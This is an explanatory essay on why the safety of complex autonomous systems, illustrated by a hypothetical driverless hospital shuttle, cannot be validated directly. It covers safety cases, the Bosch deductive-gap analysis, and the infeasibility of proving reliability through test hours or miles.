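# Arguing that a complex system is safe when its validity cannot be checked directly

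## What it means to validate a system

Validating a system means establishing whether it serves its real purpose in the setting where people use it. Engineers validate medical devices, railway signals and flight software, and each field has its own procedures. Those procedures are not enough for systems that act without a human operator in places that nobody can describe completely. Automated road vehicles are the best-known example, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, raise the same difficulty. Nobody can check such a system against every situation it will face, so its makers have to argue from evidence that it is safe enough.

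To explain the terms, suppose a town wants to run a small driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital, on a fixed two-mile loop of ordinary streets. The shuttle carries eight people, some of them standing, at no more than 15 mph. It shares the road with cars, buses and bicycles, crosses eight intersections, and makes one left turn across oncoming traffic with no separate signal phase for the turn.

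The town is invented, but most details of its shuttle are drawn from real ones. USDOT, the US transport department, put the cruising speed of such vehicles at around 10 to 15 mph. The US National Academies describe a Las Vegas service that ran in mixed downtown traffic through eight intersections. According to National Academies guidance on low-speed automated vehicles, safety operators were sometimes told to take manual control for left turns. The town is more ambitious in having no attendant on board, only a remote operator who can tell the shuttle to stop but cannot drive it. Safe-D, a US university research centre that studied an EasyMile shuttle on public roads in 2021 and 2022, found that every automated shuttle up to then had carried an attendant.

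### Verification and validation

Verification means checking a system against a written specification. Standing passengers fall when a vehicle brakes or turns sharply, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, therefore contains a limit for them. Unless a specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle with standing passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s², and the rate at which that acceleration changes to 5 m/s³. (These are the figures of the original text, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended.)

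An engineer can test the shuttle against the first number with an accelerometer in an empty car park. If the shuttle brakes at 2.0 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s², the two accelerations act at right angles and combine to √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 m/s², so the shuttle fails. If it brakes at 1.8 m/s² instead, the total is 2.34 m/s² and it passes. Two engineers with good instruments should agree on the result. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2021), an international standard for low-speed automated driving on predefined routes, contains more performance requirements of this kind, along with test procedures.

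Validation means checking that both the shuttle and its specification are right for these streets. Under the same limit of 2.4 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 15 mph (6.7 m/s) needs 9.4 metres to stop, before any allowance for reaction time. Braking at 4.0 m/s² would shorten that to 5.6 metres. A hospital loop carries people on crutches, for whom even 2.4 m/s² may be too rough. It also runs past parked cars, and a child may step out from between them seven metres ahead. The regulation sensibly allows harder braking in an emergency, but somebody has to decide what the shuttle should treat as an emergency. If that person writes a bad decision into the specification, the shuttle can pass every test derived from the specification and still brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, throwing a patient to the floor.

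Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), four engineers at Bosch, draw a similar distinction between verification and validation in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. They describe verification as a search for differences between representations that someone could, at least in principle, write down in full. Validation compares how the shuttle actually behaves with what the passengers, the town and the people on the pavement need from it, and no complete description of those needs exists.

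### Valid does not mean free of risk

Poddey and colleagues call a system valid if it carries no unreasonable risk to its users or society and, less importantly, to its manufacturer. Most regulators set about the same standard, which is weaker than the unqualified assurance of safety the town would like for its shuttle. Poddey and colleagues call a system with no risk at all "perfectly valid", and they hold that no complex system in a public setting will ever reach that state.

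The shuttle shows why, since a cyclist can ride into its side while it waits at a stop, and a passenger can trip on the step. Keeping the shuttle in its depot would prevent both, but then the patients would drive, walk or miss their appointments, and each of these has its own risk. Stopping at the first sign of doubt doesn't remove all risk either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, points out that no response is safe everywhere, and that an immediate stop can itself do harm when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. Stopping the shuttle halfway through its left turn could also do harm.

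ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronic systems, defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context by the moral ideas of their society. This is probably true, but it gives engineers nothing to measure. Regulators have looked to human driving for a firmer standard. Under the EU regulation, risk is unreasonable when the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. For the hospital loop, the comparison would be a minibus with a paid driver on similar streets, which is harder to match than the average private car on all roads.

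The United Nations has chosen a slightly different standard. In June 2026 its forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, gives the fuller phrase "competent and careful". One text will bind the countries that apply it, probably including the EU and Japan. The other is a template that the United States, China and others may adopt. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty parties six months to object to the binding text, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

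The difference between the yardsticks could matter because real minibus drivers are sometimes tired or on the phone, so a shuttle might improve on their record and still fall short of a careful driver. Under the EU text, which supplies no number, the manufacturer has to define the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where they exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. Poddey and colleagues add that tolerated risk changes over time and depends on what causes a loss as well as on how large it is. For example, residents might accept a crash caused by a burst tyre more readily than one caused by a flaw that every shuttle in the fleet shares.

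### Open contexts and the operational design domain

A welding robot in a car plant often works inside a fenced cell with one gate, and a switch cuts power to the arm when somebody opens the gate. The engineers know which parts arrive on the conveyor, how level the floor is and how bright the lamps are. New parts appear only when someone in the plant decides to bring them in. The engineers' description of the cell may contain mistakes, but they can complete it because the fence keeps out nearly everything they haven't listed.

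A street, which has no such fence, is what Poddey and colleagues call an open context. The term covers two problems. First, the street has more features, and more interactions among them, than anyone can list. For example, a police officer may wave the shuttle through a red light just as a wheelchair user rolls backwards off a ramp and an ambulance comes up behind them both. Second, the street keeps changing after the shuttle goes into service. Rental scooters arrive, the hospital moves its entrance, and local drivers learn that the shuttle always gives way and begin to cut in front of it. A description of the street that was adequate in spring may be out of date by autumn, even if the vehicle has not changed.

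Some operating contexts are more open than others. The National Academies classify shuttle projects by what else uses the route, from an exclusive guideway planned in Jacksonville, through a park path shared with pedestrians and cyclists in Arlington, Texas, to mixed traffic in Detroit. Routes that expose the vehicle to fewer other users are easier to automate and hold fewer surprises. A town with enough money could make the context much less open by building a guideway.

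Without a guideway, the usual tool is the operational design domain: the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is designed to work. The shuttle's domain might be the mapped loop between six in the morning and nine at night, on roads with posted limits under 35 mph, with no snow, no more than moderate rain, and lane markings that its cameras can read. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets these boundaries, and the vehicle must recognise them, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the domain. When it reaches a boundary, for example because fog settles on the hospital hill, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre". This means slowing to a standstill in the safest available place, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4.0 m/s², and warning the operator if there is one.

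Restricting the operating domain makes the problem smaller, and it is hard to imagine a responsible service without such limits. But the street is still less controlled than a factory cell. Although the domain excludes snow and midnight, the vehicle can still encounter police officers, wheelchair users and ambulances within the manufacturer's limits.

### A small assurance case

Before the shuttle runs, the town council will want reasons to believe it is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. BSI's *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, limits the argument to a specific application and operating environment. A safety case for the hospital loop therefore does not cover the same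 vehicle on a university campus across town.

The practice developed in British nuclear licensing in the decades after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. It spread to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and a public inquiry recommended that operators justify the safety of each installation to a regulator. Britain's privatised railways came under a similar duty in 1994. In all three industries, operators now had to explain why their plant was safe, instead of relying on an inspector to check it against a list.

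A safety case for the shuttle starts from a top claim: *this shuttle, with its current software and no staff on board, carries no unreasonable risk on the station–hospital loop within its operational design domain.* Nobody can test this claim directly, so the developer breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Each piece of evidence supports its claim only if certain assumptions are true, and a good safety case includes those assumptions explicitly.

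| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects people and vehicles in its path in time to stop | Track tests with dummies, simulated runs, supervised drives on the loop | The dummies and simulated pedestrians resemble the people near a hospital |
| It turns left only when the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough | Speed records from a roadside sensor, simulated turns | Drivers keep to roughly the speeds on record |
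| It recognises the edge of its domain and comes to a safe stop | Tests in artificial rain and fog, deliberate faults in the sensors | Every stretch of the loop has a safe place to stop |
| Staff respond quickly after a stop or a crash | Drills with the remote operator and the fire service | The mobile network covers the whole loop |
| The developer notices if any of this ceases to hold | A monitoring plan and a reporting procedure | Staff report near misses as well as crashes |

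To get from the five sub-claims to the top claim, the developer also has to argue that they cover every serious way the shuttle could do harm, and that the remaining risk is no greater than that of a minibus with a careful driver. If the team forgot that the doors can close on a slow passenger's arm, all five sub-claims could be true and the top claim false. Readers of a safety case tend to examine the evidence, which is extensive, more closely than this argument, which may take up only a paragraph. Safety cases have failed in practice, and the failure of one for a British military aircraft had fatal results.

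Real safety cases cover much the same ground at greater length. TRL, a British transport laboratory, published its *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles* for trials in London. It has sections on the operational design domain, route assessment, the selection and training of safety drivers, incident response, cyber security and insurance. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) presents a method that starts from the autonomous system together with its environment and ends in a safety case for the system. Under the UN texts, a manufacturer seeking approval must submit a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, for an authority to review. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*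 (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes that monitoring as closely linked to the safety case.

A councillor reading the evidence column will find descriptions and samples. The simulated runs, the monitoring plan and the reporting procedure are descriptions, and somebody chose what to put in them. The track tests, the supervised drives and the speed records are samples from certain days and certain traffic. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a simulation is only as good as its model and assumptions, and that a physical test covers only the scenarios and hours it includes. The operational design domain is also a description, one that records the design intent. The *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, proposes that developers also write down a "target operating domain". This second domain is meant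 to record the reality of deployment, but once someone has written it down, it is a description too.

The top claim is about how the shuttle will operate on the loop next winter, with passengers and drivers who have not yet encountered it. The council can usefully read the whole file, ride in the vehicle and have an independent laboratory repeat every test. But these checks cover only descriptions and samples of the shuttle's operation, so the council will still have to judge how well they represent its operation next winter.

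## The 2019 Bosch analysis of why validity cannot be checked directly

The council's trouble with the shuttle is one case of a general problem, and Poddey and colleagues looked for its source. When they wrote, developers of automated cars were proposing test mileage, simulation and formal methods as ways to validate their systems, and some claimed that a single method was enough. The Bosch analysis explains why none of these methods can show by itself that a system is valid, however much a developer uses it.

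### Purpose, context and realisation

Poddey and colleagues divide any engineering task into a purpose, a context, and a realisation, which is the thing somebody builds to serve the purpose in that context. The shuttle's purpose is to carry people between the station and the hospital. Its context is the two-mile loop, and its realisation is the vehicle with its sensors, software and remote operator. The three form a triad, which Poddey and colleagues write as T. Triads occur at every level of detail, so the sensor on the shuttle's door has its own purpose, context and realisation.

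Nobody can describe any of the three completely. The context can't be fully described because the street has endless features and constantly changes. The purpose can't be either, because people leave most of what they expect unsaid. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the intended purpose, which someone has put into words, from the aimed purpose, which is what people meant. For example, a town may ask for a shuttle that gives way to pedestrians, but it doesn't want the shuttle to wait all morning beside a bus queue. Residents could settle that case at once if an engineer asked them, and probably most others, but neither they nor the engineer can list all the cases to ask about.

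Even with the drawings and an understanding of every part, the makers of a complex system can fail to foresee how its realisation will behave, because that behaviour emerges from the way the parts interact. Suppose the door controller opens the doors whenever the shuttle stands still within five metres of a stop, and the braking software halts the shuttle four metres short of a stop to avoid a cyclist. Both parts work as designed, but together they cause the doors to open into traffic.

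The three parts also depend on one another. Metal railings along the route matter if the shuttle uses radar, and the heat from a bus's exhaust matters only if it has a thermal camera. The purpose changes with the vehicle as well. Without an attendant, the shuttle has to do whatever the attendant did, including noticing that a passenger has fallen. A change of route also changes what people expect of the vehicle, so the engineers can't finish the three descriptions one at a time.

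### Three versions of the triad

The engineers work only with their picture of the triad, so Poddey and colleagues distinguish three versions of the triad. The modelled triad, T̄, is everything the engineers believe about the purpose, the context and the shuttle, whether it is in a document, in code or only in their heads. The effective triad, T†, is the actual purpose, context and shuttle. The perfectly valid triad, T̃, is the risk-free ideal. No real shuttle will reach it, so Poddey and colleagues aim for the larger set of valid systems, written T̃ + loss, whose possible losses stay below the level that society finds unacceptable.

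For example, when the shuttle stops on the hospital hill, the modelled version brakes from 15 mph to a standstill in 9.4 metres. The effective version may need 12 metres on wet leaves. In a perfectly valid version, no stop would ever hurt anyone on the road or standing in the vehicle.

The condition that Poddey and colleagues would like a system to meet, which they call cond1, links the three versions. Slightly simplified in its notation, it reads:

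cond1: (T̄ ≈ T†, sufficiently and robustly) ∧ (T† ∈ {T̃ + loss}, robustly)

The first half requires the model to approximate the effective system well enough. The second half requires the effective system to belong to the set of valid ones. "Robustly" means that both conditions must remain true under stress, such as when the weather or traffic differs from what the engineers expected.

The first half is necessary because a shuttle that its engineers misunderstand may be safe only while two faults offset each other. Suppose the brakes deliver 1.6 m/s², not the 2.4 the engineers believe. Suppose also that the speed sensor reads too high, so the shuttle drives at 12 mph when its display shows 15. It then stops in 9.0 metres, within the 9.4 that the engineers predict. When a mechanic replaces the sensor, the shuttle speeds up to a true 15 mph and its stopping distance grows to 14 metres.

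| | The real shuttle is valid | The real shuttle is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **The model matches reality** | The shuttle is safe, and the engineers know why | The engineers can find the fault by testing and analysis based on their model |
| **The model does not match reality** | The shuttle is safe by luck, and a repair or a change in traffic may end that | Tests based on the model do not reveal the danger, and a serious accident may be the first sign of it |

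The shuttle was in the lower left cell when it had both faults, and the repair moved it to the lower right. A shuttle can make the same move without any repair if the public stops tolerating a kind of loss it used to accept. Independent measurements can reveal some of these mismatches, but only where somebody thought to make them.

Nobody can inspect either half of cond1 directly. To check the first half completely, an engineer would have to compare the model with reality point by point. But anything the engineer records about the real shuttle, including a log of its test drives, is another model with omissions. Such logs are only samples, though they will often show a large mismatch.

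The second half would require a known boundary between valid and invalid systems. Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could tell whether any possible triad is perfectly valid. If engineers had this boundary in writing, validation would become verification, but the boundary would be too intricate for anyone to handle. Engineers have to estimate the boundary instead, and it is blurred because nobody can say exactly how much loss society accepts. Poddey and colleagues therefore replace cond1 with a condition made up of things that engineers can examine.

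### The deductive gap

Engineers get from a purpose to a working shuttle through a series of descriptions, each derived from the one before. Poddey and colleagues call each step a deduction, using the word loosely to include generalising from observations as well as reasoning from premises. Each step depends on assumptions, and where an assumption is false, the new description departs from the earlier one or from reality. They call this departure the deductive gap. *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (2019), a shorter conference version of the analysis, identifies it as the root cause of the whole problem.

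The idea builds on *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, an earlier paper by Spanfelner, Richter and other engineers at Bosch and the inspection company TÜV SÜD. The paper starts from the seemingly complete safety goal that a car must not activate its emergency brake unintentionally. An engineer might make this testable by requiring that the brake not activate if the car detects no obstacle, which equates "unintended" with "no obstacle detected". A shuttle that detects a drifting plastic bag and brakes hard for it satisfies this requirement but violates the original goal. The paper also cites a court case about an airbag whose designers had equated an accident with a certain acceleration. Other events can produce the same acceleration, and the system could not distinguish them from accidents.

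On the hospital loop, a gap might open between the first description and the second. The first description requires the shuttle not to hit anyone who enters the road. To decide how wide a strip the software should watch, an engineer assumes that people on foot or in wheelchairs move at no more than 2 m/s, a very brisk walk. At 15 mph the shuttle takes 2.8 seconds to stop at its ordinary braking limit, and such a person covers 5.6 metres in that time. The second description therefore allows the software to ignore anyone more than six metres to either side of the shuttle's path.

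But the pavement outside the hospital slopes down towards the road, and a wheelchair can roll down it at 4 m/s, crossing the six-metre strip in 1.5 seconds. If the chair enters the road eight metres ahead, a shuttle that began to brake when the chair entered the strip is still moving at about 7 mph. The shuttle will either hit the chair or have to brake hard enough to throw its standing passengers.

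Later descriptions turn the six metres into camera angles, code and settings. The people who write them normally work from the second description alone, because nobody can reconsider the whole street for every line of code. Poddey and colleagues point out that refining this material cannot restore what the second description left out. A better camera will locate the edge of the strip more exactly, and more training data will improve detection inside it, but neither will add the wheelchair on the slope. Somebody has to return to the step that introduced the assumption about speed, change it, and redo the work that followed.

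Poddey and colleagues agree that aspects missed early are the most expensive to repair, which is a reason to write much fuller descriptions at the start. But they argue that a longer description is more likely to contain mistakes, and its readers are more likely to misunderstand how its parts combine. They therefore look for a balance, in which engineers describe enough to argue about safety and leave the design some tolerance for what they have missed.

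Deductive gaps also cause a different kind of harm than worn or broken parts. A random brake sensor failure usually affects one vehicle on one day. The six-metre strip is in every shuttle the company sells, and the same danger recurs whenever a wheelchair rolls down a slope at that speed.

### Tests that share the mistake

The shuttle's testers take the speed for their dummies from the second description, so the dummies on the track and the pedestrians in the simulator all cross at between 0.5 and 2 m/s. The shuttle stops in time in all ten thousand runs. The developer enters this genuine result in the safety case as evidence for the false claim that the shuttle detects people in its path in time to stop.

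Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than one that lacks evidence. A councillor may notice an empty cell in the evidence column and ask about it, but ten thousand successful stops give nobody a reason to look further. Ten thousand more would increase everyone's confidence without testing the assumption about speed. A hospital porter who has chased a runaway wheelchair could quickly expose the mistake, because the porter knows the slope from experience rather than from the engineers' documents.

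### Older arguments about models and proofs

Philosophers and scientists had made parts of this argument long before anyone tried to approve an automated car. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a computer model of a natural system. They were concerned with models that governments use to justify decisions, such as those predicting how radioactive waste would behave in the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. By "verify" they mean demonstrating that the model is true, which is a stronger requirement than engineers mean by the word.

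They argue that such a demonstration is possible only in a closed system, where everything that affects the result is known and fixed. A mathematical proof comes close, because its symbols mean only what the mathematician says they mean. A groundwater model is far from closed because it needs figures for how easily water passes through rock. Geologists usually measure this on a small scale and then apply the results to blocks that may be kilometres wide. They would have to dig up the whole region to know the figures perfectly.

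When such a model makes a wrong prediction, it is often hard to tell whether its main idea or one of its many supporting assumptions is wrong. A correct prediction is a worse problem, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel each other, as the shuttle's weak brakes and faulty speed sensor did. Oreskes and colleagues give an everyday example of the mistake of treating a correct prediction as proof. If someone promises to stay at home whenever it rains, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining.

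They also had some evidence from practice. In five studies covered by one review, hydrologists compared forecasts from groundwater models with what had happened since. The models had fitted past measurements, but none had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a later change in it, and several had fitted their models to records too short to show the natural range of conditions. Five studies are too few to give a general failure rate, but they show that a model can fit past measurements well and still predict poorly.

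Smith (1985) came to a similar view from computer science in *The Limits of Correctness*. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the alarm doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated. Smith asked whether a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the alarm, and found no reason to think so. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, but programmers write both using the same model of the world. If that model omits the moon, a proven program can raise the same false alarm.

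Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness". He gave the example of a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14, which meets the specification, although the programmer wanted 2 and 7. He thought simulation had the same weakness, because it compares a program with a model and leaves open how well the model fits the world. He added that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, made the same distinction for predictions of physical events. They argued that people can verify the computation with a high degree of confidence, but that validating the mathematical model is the major bottleneck.

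The impossibility claim in the Bosch analysis is therefore not new, but the analysis mainly adds an account of where errors enter and how they spread. Groundwater has no purpose for a modeller to misstate, and it flows the same way whatever the modeller assumes. A shuttle developer's model, however, determines how the shuttle behaves and how engineers test it. It even affects the traffic, because local drivers adapt to the way the shuttle drives. One false assumption can therefore affect both the shuttle and the evidence for its safety, and an engineer who knows this can look for such assumptions at each step.

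### Are bridges any different?

One could object that the same argument would apply to bridges. Engineers judge bridges through models too, and nobody can list everything that will ever happen on one, yet most people cross them without anxiety. TU Delft's teaching text *Verification, Calibration and Validation* considers two models of a structure, a weight on a spring and a detailed numerical model of a tower. Neither represents the real structure exactly, but the engineer needs only a model accurate enough for the question at hand.

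There are good reasons to think that bridges are an easier case. A bridge engineer can reduce most of what people do to weights and forces, whose effects physics describes well. Spanfelner and colleagues find the same division within a single car. Anti-lock brakes and stability control rely on physical models that are complete enough to show that the design is safe. Systems that interpret and predict what other road users do need another kind of model. They think such models will never be complete enough to prevent the system from misbehaving in all circumstances, however good sensors and computers become.

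A bridge engineer who is unsure how heavy the lorries will be can also add steel, since extra strength rarely hurts anyone. The shuttle's engineers have no similar margin to add, because making one situation safer can make another worse. Harder braking protects the child in the road but endangers the patient standing in the aisle. A wider strip catches the rolling wheelchair but also makes the shuttle stop for people who are only waiting for a bus.

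Still, these are differences of degree. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways under the crowds because people adjusted their steps to the movement, which strengthened it. The designers had not allowed for this, and the bridge closed after two days until engineers had fitted dampers. In Bosch's terms, a feature of the context that the designers had left out became important because of the structure they had built. The argument therefore holds for bridges too, but it matters more when a design depends more on predicting what people will do.

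### Uncertainty from the open world and from machine learning

Automated vehicles usually recognise their surroundings with machine learning, which means that the software derives its rules from example data instead of programmers writing them all by hand. Machine learning is only part of the validation problem. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) locate uncertainty in the environment, in the system's observations of it, and in the technical system that acts on those observations. On the hospital loop, people behave unpredictably, low sun dazzles the cameras, and the software has to infer from imperfect pictures whether a shape at the kerb is about to move. All of this contributes to what Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the safety argument is complete and sound.

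Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), who work at the Technical University of Braunschweig and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, build on this account in *What's Really Different with AI?* They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The first is the open world, which affects every automated vehicle, whatever kind of software it uses. The second is specific to machine learning. A large model can have up to trillions of parameters, so engineers cannot follow how it reaches an output, and a slight change in the input can change the output greatly. Developers also have to show that their training data cover the situations the vehicle will meet.

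The analysis illustrates the distinction with an invented case. An automated vehicle drives past a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian it cannot see is about to step out between two of them. If the vehicle goes too fast to stop, the engineers can trace the fault to a specification that never mentioned hidden areas where a person might be standing. The omission would be just as dangerous in a hand-written program. If the vehicle uses machine learning, the repair also requires training data that contains examples with the hidden areas marked.

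The case is hypothetical and comes from a position paper, so it cannot show how much of the risk in real vehicles comes from each source. The two sources also overlap in practice, since a learned detector is likely to do worst in scenes that its developers did not think to include. But the distinction shows why hand-written software would not be enough. A town that insisted on it would avoid some of the shuttle's problems, but not the problem of the rolling wheelchair.

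Nolte and colleagues also restate assurance uncertainty as residual risk, which engineers can reduce but never eliminate, because some uncertainty about the open world will always remain. This slightly blurs the difference between doubt about an argument and danger on the street, since a council can have a poor safety case for a shuttle that would never hurt anyone. The point about the open world doesn't depend on the restatement.

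### What an incomplete description leaves open

Though sceptical, the older authors leave room for some confidence that a system like the shuttle is safe. Oreskes and colleagues hold that successful predictions confirm a model by degrees, and that a large and varied set of them makes the ideas behind it more likely to be sound. They quote three groundwater modellers who do not ask for certainty and "will be satisfied with engineering confidence", and call this approach commendably honest. Smith notes that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably in its real setting for a substantial period, and that a proof is at best added insurance.

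Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models called validation essential while others called it impossible. Both groups can be right if the first means checking that a model is good enough for its use and the second means proving that it is true. Poddey and colleagues ask only for the first kind of validation, since cond1 requires only a sufficient approximation.

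An incomplete description therefore rules out certainty, but it may still allow some knowledge, depending on what is missing. Burton and Herd use a scale from decision theory that runs from certainty to ignorance. Certainty means full knowledge of the real system. Under mild uncertainty, people have enough information to make a precise judgement, such as a probability. Under severe uncertainty, they can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and in ignorance they can make none.

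The shuttle developer's position on this scale depends on the question. Using data from a roadside sensor that has timed thousands of oncoming cars, the developer may be able to estimate fairly precisely how often a safe gap for the left turn appears. The developer can judge only roughly how local drivers will treat the shuttle after a year, and no calculation will let it say anything specific about dangers that nobody has imagined.

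The misleading argument makes it hard for developers to tell which of these positions they are in. A statistician could calculate a precise probability from ten thousand successful stops, but it would apply only to people who move at 2 m/s or less, and a developer who relied on it would not know that anything was missing.

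## Testing by hours and miles

The town could avoid relying on an incomplete description by running the shuttle on the real loop and counting how often it fails. Nobody would have to estimate how fast a wheelchair rolls down the hospital slope, because real wheelchairs would be rolling down it during the trial. A road trial therefore avoids the main fault of the developer's ten thousand successful stops. But serious failures are rare, so the trial has to be very long.

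### How long a test would have to last

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft before cars. Aviation requirements for the most critical equipment allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

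In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the first day. But a fault causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive, and because the inputs are unpredictable, the failures look random. Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure. If that chance varied over time, testers would need even more data.

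Suppose a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is then 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers can shorten the wait for a failure by running several copies at once.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. Even the 114 years of testing would yield only one failure, which is too few to estimate the rate with much accuracy.

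### Repairing faults along the way

In practice, testers repair the faults they find, so the program improves during the test. Statisticians take advantage of this with reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the failures so far and extrapolate it to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest repair.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 2.8 in 10¹⁵ inputs to meet the requirement, and the curve reaches that level after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a fault only after it causes a failure, and the last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000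 years to cause one. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault is between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, its average time to failure grew by a factor of 3.7, while the total running time grew by a factor of 11.7. Early repairs remove the faults that cause failures most often, and later repairs remove faults that cause them more and more rarely. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

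A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be than the old one. Most growth models assume that repairs work, or average out the ones that don't. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure, so testers still face the original problem.

### Several programs instead of one

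Aircraft designers guard against hardware failure by installing several computers and letting them vote. If the computers fail independently, a designer can multiply their failure rates. Three computers that each fail once in a million runs would produce a wrong majority only about three times in 10¹² runs. If three teams each wrote a version of the same program, and the versions also failed independently, the same calculation would apply to software, and each version would need only a modest amount of testing.

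The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli summarise. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Two independent versions with that failure rate would fail together about once in two million inputs. The 27 versions make 351 pairs, so if they were independent and equally reliable, there would be about 170 joint failures across all pairs. The actual number of coincident failures was much greater than independence would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some researchers disputed how far to trust such experiments, but others obtained the same result.

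Programs written by people who never speak to one another can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. On the hospital loop, two separately written detectors would probably both have trouble detecting a person in a dark coat against a low sun. They would also share any mistake in the specification. If both teams worked from the specification with the six-metre strip, both detectors would miss the rolling wheelchair, and a vote between them would not reveal the error.

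Extra versions make a system more reliable, but by less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, and it is very hard to measure how much less. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true figure were once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test would still probably contain no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't establish it for very reliable ones.

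### Failure-free miles

Automated cars have an easier target, because human drivers cause fatal accidents far more often than airliner software is allowed to fail. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how many miles an automated fleet would need to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

Their simplest calculation assumes that the fleet never fails during the test. Let F be the failure rate per mile that the developer wants to rule out. A fleet with exactly that rate completes n miles without a failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. A clean record is good evidence against the rate F only if such a fleet would rarely achieve one by luck. For a confidence level C, the developer needs that probability to be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

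miles = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Dividing −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, by F gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If the developer decides beforehand to tolerate one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles, calculated with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

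Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. At the distance in the last row of the table, a fleet that really is 20% better still has a one in five chance of failing to show it.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
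| To show the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
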